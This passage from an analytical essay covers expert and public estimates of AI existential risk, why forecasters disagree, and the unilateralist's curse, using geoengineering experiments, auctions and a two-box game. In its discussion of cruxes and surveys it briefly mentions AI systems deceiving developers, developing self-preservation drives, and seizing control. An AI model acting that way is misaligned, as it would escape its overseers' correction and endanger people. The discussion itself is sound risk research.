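| Experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 2026 experts' estimates for 2050 and 2100 are close to those of the 2022 superforecasters when they assume slow progress, and close to those of the 2022 AI experts when they assume rapid progress. This could be a coincidence, since the people and the questions differ, but it suggests that much of the gap between the two groups in 2022 could have come from different expectations about how fast AI would improve. Leaving aside intermediate scenarios, someone who thinks slow progress is nine times as likely as rapid progress would combine the 2026 medians for 2100, 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid, into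 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%. Someone who thinks rapid progress is nine times as likely would get 9.2% from the same medians.

Medians don't show how far apart the most extreme forecasters are. In the 2022 tournament, seven people put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero. Among the rest, the middle 90% of forecasts ran from about one in a million to 37%. If the forecasts followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that range would correspond to a standard deviation of about 1.7 factors of ten, larger than the 1.44 for the ammonia plant's truck arm. Different expectations about the speed of AI progress can't explain a range this wide, because the median expert's estimate for 2100 is only five times higher if rapid progress is certain than if slow progress is certain.

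Individual forecasters are also unsure of their own answers. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, across all the panel's questions, roughly half the variation in forecasts came from the uncertainty each expert reported and half from disagreement between experts. If the questions about catastrophe follow the same pattern, experts who consider only their own uncertainty would again underestimate how wrong they might be, because they would account for only about half the variance, or about 71% of the standard deviation.

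### Two months of argument

The 2022 tournament partly tested whether the gap would close once the two sides heard each other out, since participants tried to persuade one another between June and October. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median domain expert put the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical, to find out why they disagreed. All the concerned participants were specialists, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

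The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. Neither group substantially changed its mind, so unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments is a poor explanation for the disagreement, at least among these 22 people.

Resolving a single crux was unlikely to settle the disagreement, because it would have to provide very strong evidence. To move a sceptic from a probability of 0.12% (odds of about 1 to 830) to 20% (odds of 1 to 4), an event would have to be about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. An AI system that deceived its developers, for example, would worry both groups, but a sceptic could easily expect to see that in a world where people then fixed the problem.

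Some of the gap came from how the study defined an existential catastrophe. Its definition excluded some outcomes that other people would include, such as AI systems seizing control and killing billions while a reasonable number of humans survive. When the researchers asked instead for the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. This reduced the ratio between the two groups' medians from about 170 to 32.

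In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' differing risk estimates. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a major machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. The 111 respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, but gave no probabilities.

Answers to Field's survey formed two clusters. Respondents who saw AI as a tool that people can control tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving system, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who saw AI as an agent that people might not be able to control expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation. Overall, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and the standard deviation was 1.19 points, which is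 wide for a five-point scale. Industry researchers and engineers averaged 3.57 on this statement, and safety researchers averaged 1.57. But the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them, and Field recruited most of them through a single fellowship.

People can think a risk is overstated and still take it seriously. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43% agreed that the risk is overstated, and the two shares add up to more than 100%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1% but keeps hearing 20% could agree with both without contradiction.

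Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research on AI safety. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. This difference is suggestive, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn such terms. Knowing another of these terms had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

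His experiment gives the idea little support. Each participant read one of four passages, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI, and then rated the statements again. Views barely moved, and the warnings had about the same effect as the news article. Only 87 people completed the second rating, about 22 per passage, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Reading a short passage is also a weaker test than two months of discussion, although neither changed many minds. A group that discusses a risk before acting may therefore not narrow its range of estimates as much as it hopes.

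### Who answers and what they are asked

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which adapted the AI Impacts question on extinction and disempowerment. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% bracket, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The paper attributes the difference largely to who chose to attend, but also to small changes in the question, the use of brackets instead of free answers, and more than two years of progress in AI.

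Selection can also make a group look more united than the field it comes from. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers on existential risk estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25%, and nobody gave less than 5%. The middle half of answers ran from 14% to 50%, a factor of less than four. The organisers had invited people who work on these dangers, so the sceptics who gave the lowest forecasts in the 2022 tournament were mostly absent. Judging the spread from this group alone would make a dangerously low estimate seem very unlikely.

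In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers about outcomes like extinction in four different ways to check whether the wording affected its result. According to its *FAQ*, the median estimate was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other, and the project considers the finding robust. The share of researchers giving at least 10% varied somewhat more, from 38% to 51% depending on the wording.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had a different objection. He told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had declined to take the 2023 survey because many of its questions were written from the perspective of people who already expect doom. Some required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task would exist. Agreement among the four versions shows that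 the median does not depend on one phrase, but all four could share the same slant.

The survey's forecasts of when machines will outperform people were much less stable. The latest respondents thought there was an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 56 years apart, and AI Impacts does not know why. If specialists can be this inconsistent about their own subject, their estimates of extinction may also depend on which questions they are asked.

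Wording had its largest effect among members of the public, in a test connected with the 2022 tournament. When the researchers asked for the chance of human extinction in the usual way, the median answer was 5%. When they also gave the odds of other unlikely events for reference, it was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. People who seldom handle small probabilities may use 5% to mean "unlikely". But seeing a list of tiny odds can also lower people's answers, so the lower figure is not necessarily closer to what they believe. Wording may affect specialists less, but the gap between a forecast of one in a million and a forecast of 5% could still partly reflect differences in how specialists use numbers.

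Estimates are also much higher when less severe events count as catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10% for 18 of the risks. The definition of "catastrophic" included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a severe enough failure of banking software could qualify without killing anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 800 million people by 2030 at 0.08% or 1%, depending on the pace of AI progress. Their median estimate for an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage was 62% by 2050.

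A summary can misstate even a correctly worded answer. The Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the state of AI most closely matched the rapid scenario. The average expert answered 23%. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the report first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress, and the Institute changed the text after critics objected. The two differ because an expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid.

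### Figures from interviews

Public statements attract far more attention than surveys. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accusing the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team there that works on aligning AI systems with human values, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed his figure alongside earlier ones from the heads of AI companies. The table adds estimates from other insiders and from critics at both extremes.

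| Person | Estimate | Of what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Below 1% | p(doom) | 2023 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills everyone within a decade | September 2026 |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction within a decade | September 2026 |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction | 2026 |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | Up to 20% | Catastrophe from AI | By September 2026 |
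| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | 2025 |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | 2026 |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI researcher | 99% | Existential catastrophe | 2024 |

The rows have little in common, as the third column shows. Amodei's phrase could cover a disaster that most people survive, and several estimates have no end date.

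Even the estimates attributed to Hinton alone range from 10% to about 50%. He endorsed 10% in a BBC interview, days after Hubinger's figure had made headlines, but added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Axios attributes an earlier range of 10% to 20% to him, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists him at about 50%. He may have had a different event or period in mind each time, or changed his mind, but anyone compiling a table can make him look moderate or alarmed by choosing the source.

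Other well-known statements include no overall probability. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who joined the company's board that September, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that everyone will die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods. Getting an overall probability from their claim would also require an estimate of whether anyone will build it.

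Press summaries also introduce errors. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly gives Hubinger's figure as his own estimate for the next ten years. The summary above the article attributes the estimate to Anthropic's safety researchers in general and changes the period to "this decade", which would end about six years sooner.

Critics also doubt that such numbers measure anything. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Humanity's survival would not refute a forecast of 10%. People can still test the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, and the same article examines one of them. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, explains that making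 a lethal virus requires the right parts in the right order at the right temperature, so a virus designed by an AI system would probably fail. His argument is a reason to lower the estimate for that route, but not for the others.

Axios notes that within a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The break-even formula gives the same result whether 10% means "I have no idea" or is based on a failure record, but new evidence should move the first estimate much further than the second.

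The figure of 10% also turns up suspiciously often. It was the median estimate among AI researchers, and Hinton, Hubinger and Nanda all used it in 2026. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, the systems behind chatbots, from 33 developers, whose answers also came out at about 10%. According to the paper, these answers are not independent and probably reflect the models' training data, which includes published polls of experts. Researchers may likewise give 10% because they have read that it is the usual figure, which would make the agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

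### From a century's risk to one release

The survey estimates of the chance of catastrophe this century cover every AI system that anyone may build over several decades. The single-approval model requires a different estimate, of the harm from one action, such as releasing a single system.

For a particular release, the relevant probability is the difference that the release makes:

added risk = chance of catastrophe with the release − chance without it

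Suppose, with invented figures, that one researcher puts the risk of catastrophe this century at 10% but expects almost all of it to come from much more capable systems in the 2040s. She thinks withholding the current model would reduce the total to 9.99%, so releasing it adds 0.01 percentage points. A colleague puts the century's risk at only 1% but thinks half of it depends on this model, so by his estimate the release adds 0.5 points. Ranking the two by p(doom) would therefore be misleading when deciding whether to release the model, because his estimate of the risk it adds is fifty times hers even though his total is a tenth of hers.

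The added risk also depends on what other developers will do. A company's choice is decisive only if every other developer holds back, so the company should estimate the added risk on that assumption. The result could be much higher than if it assumes that a rival will release something similar next month, in which case its own release changes very little. None of the survey questions covers this estimate.

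The standard deviation of 1.7 factors of ten from the 2022 tournament and the much smaller spread among the leaders who met in 2026 therefore cannot be used directly in the formula for wrong approvals, because either could be far too large or far too small for a given release. A usable figure would have to come from an exercise like the one at the ammonia plant. Several teams would separately estimate the risk of the same kind of harm over the same period, both with and without the release of the same model.

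## When the differences come from values, interests or self-selection

Teams that did such an exercise could agree exactly on how much risk a release adds and still disagree about going ahead. The basic model leaves this out because it treats every disagreement as random error in estimating a value that is the same for everyone. People also disagree because they want different things, or because some of them stand to gain. The doubters may never have acquired the ability to act, and occasionally a lone optimist knows something the others don't. A remedy designed for random error can fail in any of these cases.

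### When nobody has made a mistake

Suppose three governments agree that a sulphate programme has a 1% chance of ending in disaster, but only one thinks the benefit justifies that risk. If one government's approval is enough for the programme to proceed, that government still decides the outcome, and a larger group is still more likely to include a member unusually willing to take the risk. However, further research would not resolve the three governments' disagreement.

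We need a standard other than the true value to say that such a group acts "too often". One candidate is total welfare, the sum of everybody's gains and losses. Another is the preference of the median person. The two can conflict. If an action gives one person a benefit of 10 and four others a loss of 1 each, it raises total welfare by 6, but the median person opposes it. By the total welfare standard, letting the one enthusiast go ahead produces the right result.

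Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, works through this problem for cooling the planet. Each country has a preferred amount of cooling, *x*, and loses more the further the actual amount, *y*, is from it:

- if there is too much cooling, the loss is λ × (*y* − *x*)
- if there is too little, the loss is (1 − λ) × (*x* − *y*).

The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and a value above one half means that overcooling by a given amount is worse than undercooling by that amount. Weitzman assumes that cooling costs almost nothing and that other countries cannot easily reverse it, so any country that wants more can add it. Cooling increases until the country that wants the most is satisfied. He calls that country the dominant free driver.

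In this example, three countries have equal populations. A wants 0.5 degrees of cooling, B wants 1 degree and C wants 2, so C sets the level at 2 degrees for everybody. The table gives the three countries' combined loss at different levels of cooling. A country loses one point for each degree below what it wants. For each degree above, it loses one point in the middle column and three in the last column.

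| Cooling | Total loss, too much and too little equally bad | Total loss, too much three times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 degrees (A's choice) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 degree (B's choice) | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 degrees (C's choice) | 2.5 | 7.5 |

Two degrees of cooling is too much in either column, and more than the median country wants. But if overcooling and undercooling are equally bad, C's unilateral programme is still better than no programme, as Weitzman acknowledges is possible in a footnote. If overcooling is three times as bad, the programme does more than twice as much harm as doing nothing. The countries behave identically in both columns, so whether C's action is merely excessive or worse than nothing depends entirely on the weight given to overcooling.

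Weitzman proves that a vote can find the level with the lowest total loss if the required majority matches the weight. He suggests, somewhat arbitrarily, treating overcooling as three times as bad, which makes λ three quarters. Raising the level then requires three quarters of the votes, and lowering it requires one quarter. In the example, all three countries would vote to go from nothing to 0.5 degrees. Only B and C, with two thirds of the votes, would vote to continue to 1 degree, so cooling would stop at 0.5, the best level in the last column. The proof requires every country to suffer equally from each degree of error, which Weitzman concedes is a very strong assumption. He also calls his proposal almost surely naive, since there are few precedents for binding international votes.

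Differences in values also weaken the argument for raising one's threshold, because a refusal is weaker evidence that the action is harmful. In the earlier model, true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the only other actor goes ahead whenever the action looks good to it, and it has declined. A careful actor with the same values should then go ahead only if its own estimate is above 0.84. If the two actors' preferences instead differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold drops to 0.58. An actor who cares about total welfare still has a separate reason to hold back, because the other party's dislike of the outcome itself reduces total welfare.

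### Free driving in the laboratory

*Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020) tested Weitzman's prediction with 144 students in Bologna. The students made decisions in teams of two, and the instructions described the task only as "production" and didn't mention the climate. Each team played ten rounds with one other team, then another 15 in a group of six teams.

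In each round, a team received 150 points and could buy up to 15 units of production at 4 points each. It lost 10 points for every unit by which the group's total production differed from the team's ideal total. Two teams in each group had an ideal of 2 units, two had 6 and two had 10. Everyone knew these numbers, so disagreement could come only from the teams' different ideals.

A total of 6 would have earned the group the most points. The actual total averaged 9.8, and the teams that wanted 10 did 86% of the production. Groups earned 82% of the maximum, slightly less than the 87% that theory predicted. The teams that wanted 10 averaged 115 points a round, while those that wanted 2 averaged 70.

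Under the payoff rule, groups would have earned 75% of the maximum if nobody had produced anything, so free driving was a little better than inaction for the group as a whole. It was much worse for the teams that wanted 2, which would have earned 130 points each under inaction.

In half of the sessions, teams could also spend points to cancel other teams' production, as a country might release particles that warm the planet. In theory, this should bring the total back to 6, but teams should keep only 67% of the maximum because they waste so many points working against each other. The total averaged 5.97, but it was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of rounds. It was zero or less in about 23% of rounds and 15 or more in about 16%. Groups kept just 34% of the maximum, and even the teams with the middle preference earned less than when no team could cancel production. Abatayo and colleagues attribute most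 of the loss to these swings, which arose because teams could not predict what the others would do.

The teams could not talk to one another, sign treaties or impose sanctions. Governments can do all three, so the experiment probably overstates how far a real free driver would push the outcome. But it shows that people with full information and no estimation errors can overshoot the best level by more than half.

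### Estimates from people who stand to gain

Someone who will profit from an action, or whose career depends on it, may give a lower risk estimate without meaning to deceive anyone, as NASA's managers perhaps did for the Shuttle. If everyone able to act has a similar interest, their estimates all shift in the same direction, and this shift adds to the amount by which the most favourable estimate is already too optimistic. For example, if five people all overrate the action by 0.5 standard deviations, the highest estimate is on average 1.66 standard deviations too high instead of 1.16.

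The next table gives the chance that five judges go ahead with an action whose true value is −1, when their errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.

| Shared shift towards approval | One named person decides | Anyone may act | Majority | The average decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 58% | 3% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 84% | 17% | 13% |
| 1 | 50% | 97% | 50% | 50% |

The threshold of 1.13 corrects for five people being able to act alone, but not for a bias they all share. With that threshold, the harmful action goes ahead 8% of the time if the estimates are unbiased and 23% of the time if they are all too favourable by 0.5. Each judge would have to raise the threshold by another 0.5 to get back to 8%. A shared bias towards pessimism has the opposite effect, and Bostrom and colleagues note in their 2013 working paper that it could partly cancel the unilateralist's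 curse.

A second approval is also less useful when reviewers have a stake in the outcome. If a laboratory requires two approvals, unbiased reviewers both approve the harmful action 2.5% of the time, but this rises to 9.5% with a shared shift of 0.5. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, sees this weakness in the dispute about making influenza viruses more transmissible. When challenged by critics, the researchers tended to rely on internal reviews, on reviewers with closely aligned priorities and on general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge. He thinks scientists naturally defend their own field, but points out that they developed these checks for ordinary research problems and that there was no reason to expect them to work for a small chance of an enormous disaster.

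An action that turns out worse than its sponsor predicted is not by itself evidence that the sponsor was biased. Eliasson and Fosgerau make this point about roads and railways in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (2013). Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had found that such projects typically cost more and deliver less than forecast. They concluded that promoters must have misrepresented the projects, since honest forecasts would be too pessimistic as often as too optimistic. Eliasson and Fosgerau reply that this holds across all forecasts, but governments build the projects that look best on paper, which tend to be those with overoptimistic forecasts (the optimizer's curse).

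Eliasson and Fosgerau illustrated the effect with 461 Swedish transport proposals. They treated the official costs and benefits as the true values, added random errors, and selected the 100 proposals that then seemed to offer the most benefit for the money. The forecasts were unbiased by construction, but the selected projects still showed cost overruns and benefit shortfalls. A stricter cut-off makes the overruns and shortfalls worse, even though it improves the average quality of the projects that get built. They accept that there is also substantial evidence of deception by promoters.

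Their analysis also suggests a way to tell selection from interest. If errors add to a project's true value, selection should inflate the estimates of bad projects much more than those of good ones, because a bad project can pass only with a large favourable error, while an excellent one would pass with almost any error. A shared interest inflates the estimates of all projects. The table applies this to a single judge who approves anything with an estimate above zero.

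| True value of approved project | Average overestimate, selection only | Average overestimate, selection plus a shared shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.53 | 1.64 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.52 |

For bad projects, it is hard to tell whether overestimates come from selection or from a shared bias. For very good projects, selection causes almost no overestimation, so any large overestimate must come from a shared bias. An investigator checking whether forecasters are biased should therefore look at successes as well as failures.

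This takes a long record of completed projects, which nobody has for new and dangerous technologies. The alternative is to give the same documents to people with nothing at stake, as the ammonia project did, and compare their average estimate with the average among those who stand to gain. Selecting the most favourable estimate affects neither average. A gap between the averages therefore suggests that interests influenced the estimates, unless those who stand to gain have information that the documents leave out.

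### Who becomes able to act

Most people who can release an altered virus or a powerful AI system have spent years acquiring the means. Those who thought it a bad idea at the outset mostly did something else. Bostrom and colleagues raise this as an objection to polling only those capable of acting, since the poll leaves out people who could have become capable but stopped because they judged the action harmful.

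The size of the effect depends on how closely the errors in people's later estimates correlate with the errors in their first. Suppose a technology has a true value of −1, and many potential developers each estimate its value with a standard deviation of 1. About 16% get an estimate above zero and acquire the technology. Years later they estimate its value again, and the correlation between their first and second errors is 0.5. Of those who acquired the technology, 39% now consider it beneficial. If those who stayed out had also made a second estimate, the figure for the whole group would still have been 16%.

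| Five people able to act | Anyone may act | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 58% | 3% |
| Self-selected | 92% | 31% |

Self-selection makes a majority vote about ten times as likely to approve the harmful technology. The vote removes the most optimistic member's advantage, but it still leaves out the opinions of people who declined to take part. If there are five capable developers, about 32 people considered the question and 27 of them declined. A developer who sees four others should also count those 27 as refusals, if the developer can find out about them.

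Self-selection also occurs when people leave a project. Bostrom and colleagues recount that the physicist Joseph Rotblat set off Britain's atomic bomb project in 1939 by confiding in colleagues, because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb. He later left the Manhattan Project because he concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. When someone resigns for a reason like this, the people who remain are on average more favourable to the project than the group was before, even if none of them has changed their mind.

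It is harder to show that builders really are more optimistic than other experts. Field found a gap between industry and safety researchers, but it is weak evidence because he sorted people by profession, and most engineers have no say over what their company releases. Safety researchers are also self-selected, toward pessimism, like the audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so a gap between them and builders doesn't show which group is further from the truth.

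Optimism about one's own release is what matters here. Some AI developers, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, are openly worried about the technology. But a person can consider a field dangerous and still think their own product is safe, or that it is better for a careful developer to build it than a careless one.

The best examples of optimistic builders are Rocketdyne's engineers and Ron Fouchier, who assessed the risks of their own Shuttle engines and influenza laboratory respectively. Their low estimates could reflect self-selection, a stake in the answer or better knowledge of the equipment. Researchers could partly separate these explanations by surveying people when they enter a field and again some years later. Self-selection would make newcomers more optimistic than their peers from the start, whereas a stake that grows with a career, or knowledge gained on the job, would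 widen the gap over time.

### When the outlier knows something

A lone optimist is sometimes right because they have evidence the others have not seen. How far the others should shift their estimates toward the optimist's depends on how reliable that estimate is compared with theirs and on whether their own errors are independent of one another.

Suppose four people each estimate an action's value at −1 and a fifth estimates it at +2. The standard way to combine independent estimates is to weight each by one over its variance, so an estimate with half the typical error of another gets four times its weight.

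| Situation | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| All five equally reliable and independent | −0.4 |
| Fifth person's typical error is a quarter of the others' | +1.4 |
| Fifth person's typical error is twice the others' | −0.8 |
| All five equally reliable, but the four share exactly the same errors | +0.5 |

In the first row, the fifth person's outlying estimate makes the action look less bad, but not good enough to take. To change the decision, that person has to be noticeably better informed than the others, with a typical error below about 70% of theirs. A well-designed test of the one question that worries the others could reduce the fifth person's error that much. Greater confidence is not enough, because experts' stated ranges are usually too narrow.

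The last row shows how a majority can be weaker than it looks. If the four all relied on one report, they have contributed only one estimate, and an equally reliable fifth person with separate evidence should count as much as all four together. In this example, a correlation of one third among the four is enough to change the result. A group should therefore check why its members agree before it dismisses an outlier.

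If the dissenter has read the same evidence and simply minds the possible harm less, the favourable estimate should not change anyone else's. If the dissenter stands to gain, the others should subtract the likely bias before combining the figures. They also need to hear from the people who disagree with the dissenter. Averaging all five estimates accounts for one of them being extreme, but someone who hears only the favourable one has a selected estimate and cannot tell how unusual it is.

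When the others learn only that one person has gone ahead, what they should conclude depends on how cautiously that person decided. In the model with five actors and a prior centred on zero, an action that exactly one of them takes has an average value of −0.64 if they all act on any estimate above zero. The lone decision then suggests that the action is harmful. If they all use the threshold of 1.13, the average is about +0.16, which is weak evidence that the action is beneficial.

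In principle, discussion should reveal which situation the group is in. Bostrom and colleagues cite a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann that rational people cannot continue to disagree if they started with the same beliefs and all know one another's current probabilities and that everyone is rational. Real people start from different beliefs and may not report their probabilities honestly, so disagreement after a long discussion does not prove that somebody is irrational. But if the dissenter has presented the evidence and four competent colleagues have understood it without changing their estimates, private information is no longer a good explanation for the disagreement.

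That check fails when the evidence is too dangerous to share. In another of Bostrom and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a few scientists know how to make HIV spread through the air and have to decide whether to publish. Outsiders cannot judge the discovery properly without learning what it is, and telling them would amount to publishing it.

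## How people behave when they can act alone

Researchers sometimes publish work that others might withhold. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a team that synthesised the genome of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published it. Other researchers might have held back for fear of misuse.

One case can't show whether people go ahead too often, since nobody knows what publication was worth. Lewis and colleagues therefore ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, and three supplementary studies with another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, while laypeople played economic games. In every scenario and game, the people able to act had the same goal but different information about whether the action would further it, so differences in values and interests can't explain the results.

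Participants often acted when their own information made the action look only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. That threshold is sensible for someone who decides alone, but too low when any one of several people could act. Participants also avoided sole responsibility for bad outcomes, and sometimes declined to act when the action seemed desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so overall they acted too often.

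### A game with two boxes

The fifth experiment was a simple game with a precise standard for "too often". *Unilateralist*, a simulation Baldava built for a course in 2025, sets out the rules.

1. One of two boxes, A or B, contains a prize. Each is equally likely to be the right one.
2. Each player chooses a threshold between 51% and 100%.
3. Each player privately receives a clue that points to one of the boxes, and learns the chance that the clue is right. This chance is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 51 to 100.
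4. A player imposes box B if their clue points to B and its chance of being right is at least as high as their threshold.
5. The group opens box B if anyone imposes it, and box A otherwise. It wins if the box it opens contains the prize.

Opening box A represents leaving things as they are. Someone playing alone should choose box B whenever a clue points to it, however weak the clue, and will win about 75% of the time.

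Suppose there are two players, and both use a threshold of two thirds. One receives a clue of exactly that strength, which makes the odds 2 to 1 in favour of B. Her choice matters only if the other player stays out. He stays out 8 times in 9 when the prize is in A and 4 times in 9 when it is in B, so his staying out favours A by 2 to 1. The two pieces of evidence cancel, and she should be indifferent. Two thirds is therefore the equilibrium threshold, meaning that neither player can do better by changing it while the other keeps to it.

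The table extends the calculation to larger groups. For simplicity, a clue's chance of being right can be any value between 50% and 100%.

| Players | Equilibrium threshold | Group wins if all use 50% | Group wins if all use 75% | Group wins if all use the equilibrium threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 69% | 75% |
| 3 | 74% | 70% | 82% | 82% |
| 5 | 82% | 62% | 83% | 86% |
| 10 | 89% | 53% | 76% | 89% |
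| 20 | 93% | 50% | 64% | 93% |

Twenty players have far more information between them than one player, but if each acts on even the weakest clue, the group does no better than a coin toss. Somebody almost always receives a clue pointing to B, so the group opens B almost every time. With the equilibrium threshold, each player would impose B in only about one round in 15, and the group would win 93% of the time.

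A fixed amount of caution is right for only one group size. A threshold of 75% is nearly perfect for three players but much too low for twenty. In Baldava's simulation, players who decide in the ordinary way hardly raise their thresholds as the group grows. He chose those thresholds to approximate the study's data, so they illustrate the danger but don't measure it.

### The fear of being the one to blame

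The game is well suited to detecting an aversion to responsibility. Every round ends with the prize or nothing, whichever box the group opens, so ordinary dislike of risk gives players no reason to prefer A. The size of the prize shouldn't matter either, since the equilibrium threshold is the same for the one-cent and one-dollar prizes in Baldava's version. A player who becomes more cautious when the prize is larger probably cares about how the group lost as well as whether it lost.

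To correct the group's bias, this feeling would have to be stronger in larger groups. If a player doesn't consider what the others' silence implies, but would find imposing the wrong box as unpleasant as losing two extra prizes, a wrong imposition is three times as bad for that player as a right one is good. The player then imposes a box only when the odds that it is the right one are at least 3 to 1, a probability of 75%, which is almost exactly the correct threshold for a group of three. In a group of twenty, the feeling would have to be as unpleasant as losing nearly 13 extra prizes.

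Responsibility also becomes easier to share as the group grows. If everyone acts on the weakest clue, a player who wrongly imposes B is the only one to do so 56% of the time in a group of three, but less than 1% of the time in a group of twenty. Players therefore have less reason to fear sole responsibility in a large group, where they need to be most cautious.

This fits the finding by Lewis and colleagues that responsibility aversion reduced excessive action when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high. Such groups may still act too often or too rarely. A person who is the only one able to act needs no extra caution, and in the two-box game a threshold of 75% would reduce their chance of winning from 75% to 69%.

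Research on emergencies offers a possible explanation for the aversion. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) models why people are less likely to step in when others are present. In the model, doing nothing has a value of zero, while acting can lead to a gain or a loss, and people give extra weight to the loss. The paper cites many studies in which people preferred inaction because they expected to regret a bad result more if they had caused it.

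The more familiar explanation, that bystanders leave the job to somebody else, can't account for every case. Some bystanders said afterwards that they had not expected anyone else to intervene. Researchers have also found the effect when nobody needed help, for example when people were free to take a coupon from a limited supply.

If people always became more hesitant in larger groups, the unilateralist's curse would partly correct itself. But bystanders usually have an audience, whereas players in the two-box game decide privately. A scientist who can publish without consulting anyone is more like the players. Bystanders who can see one another may also copy one another, so restraint could spread through a group, but so could action once one person has acted.

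### Why people don't allow for the others

Auctions provide a longer record of how people respond to the number of others involved. In the early 1980s, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson asked people to bid for jars of coins, and many researchers have since run auctions of items whose value bidders can only estimate. Cox and Hayne note in *Barking Up the Right Tree* that bidders in these experiments often suffered from the winner's curse.

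Cox and Hayne's own auctions show how much a bidder has to allow for. A computer chose the value of an item, between 2,500 and 22,500 experimental dollars, and gave each bidder an estimate that was equally likely to lie anywhere within 1,800 of it. With errors like these, the highest of *N* estimates is too high by an average of

1,800 × (*N* − 1) / (*N* + 1)

This comes to 900 with three bidders and 1,350 with seven. To avoid an expected loss, bidders have to bid at least that much below their estimates. If all seven bid their estimates, the winner would lose 1,350 on average, more than the 1,000 each participant started with.

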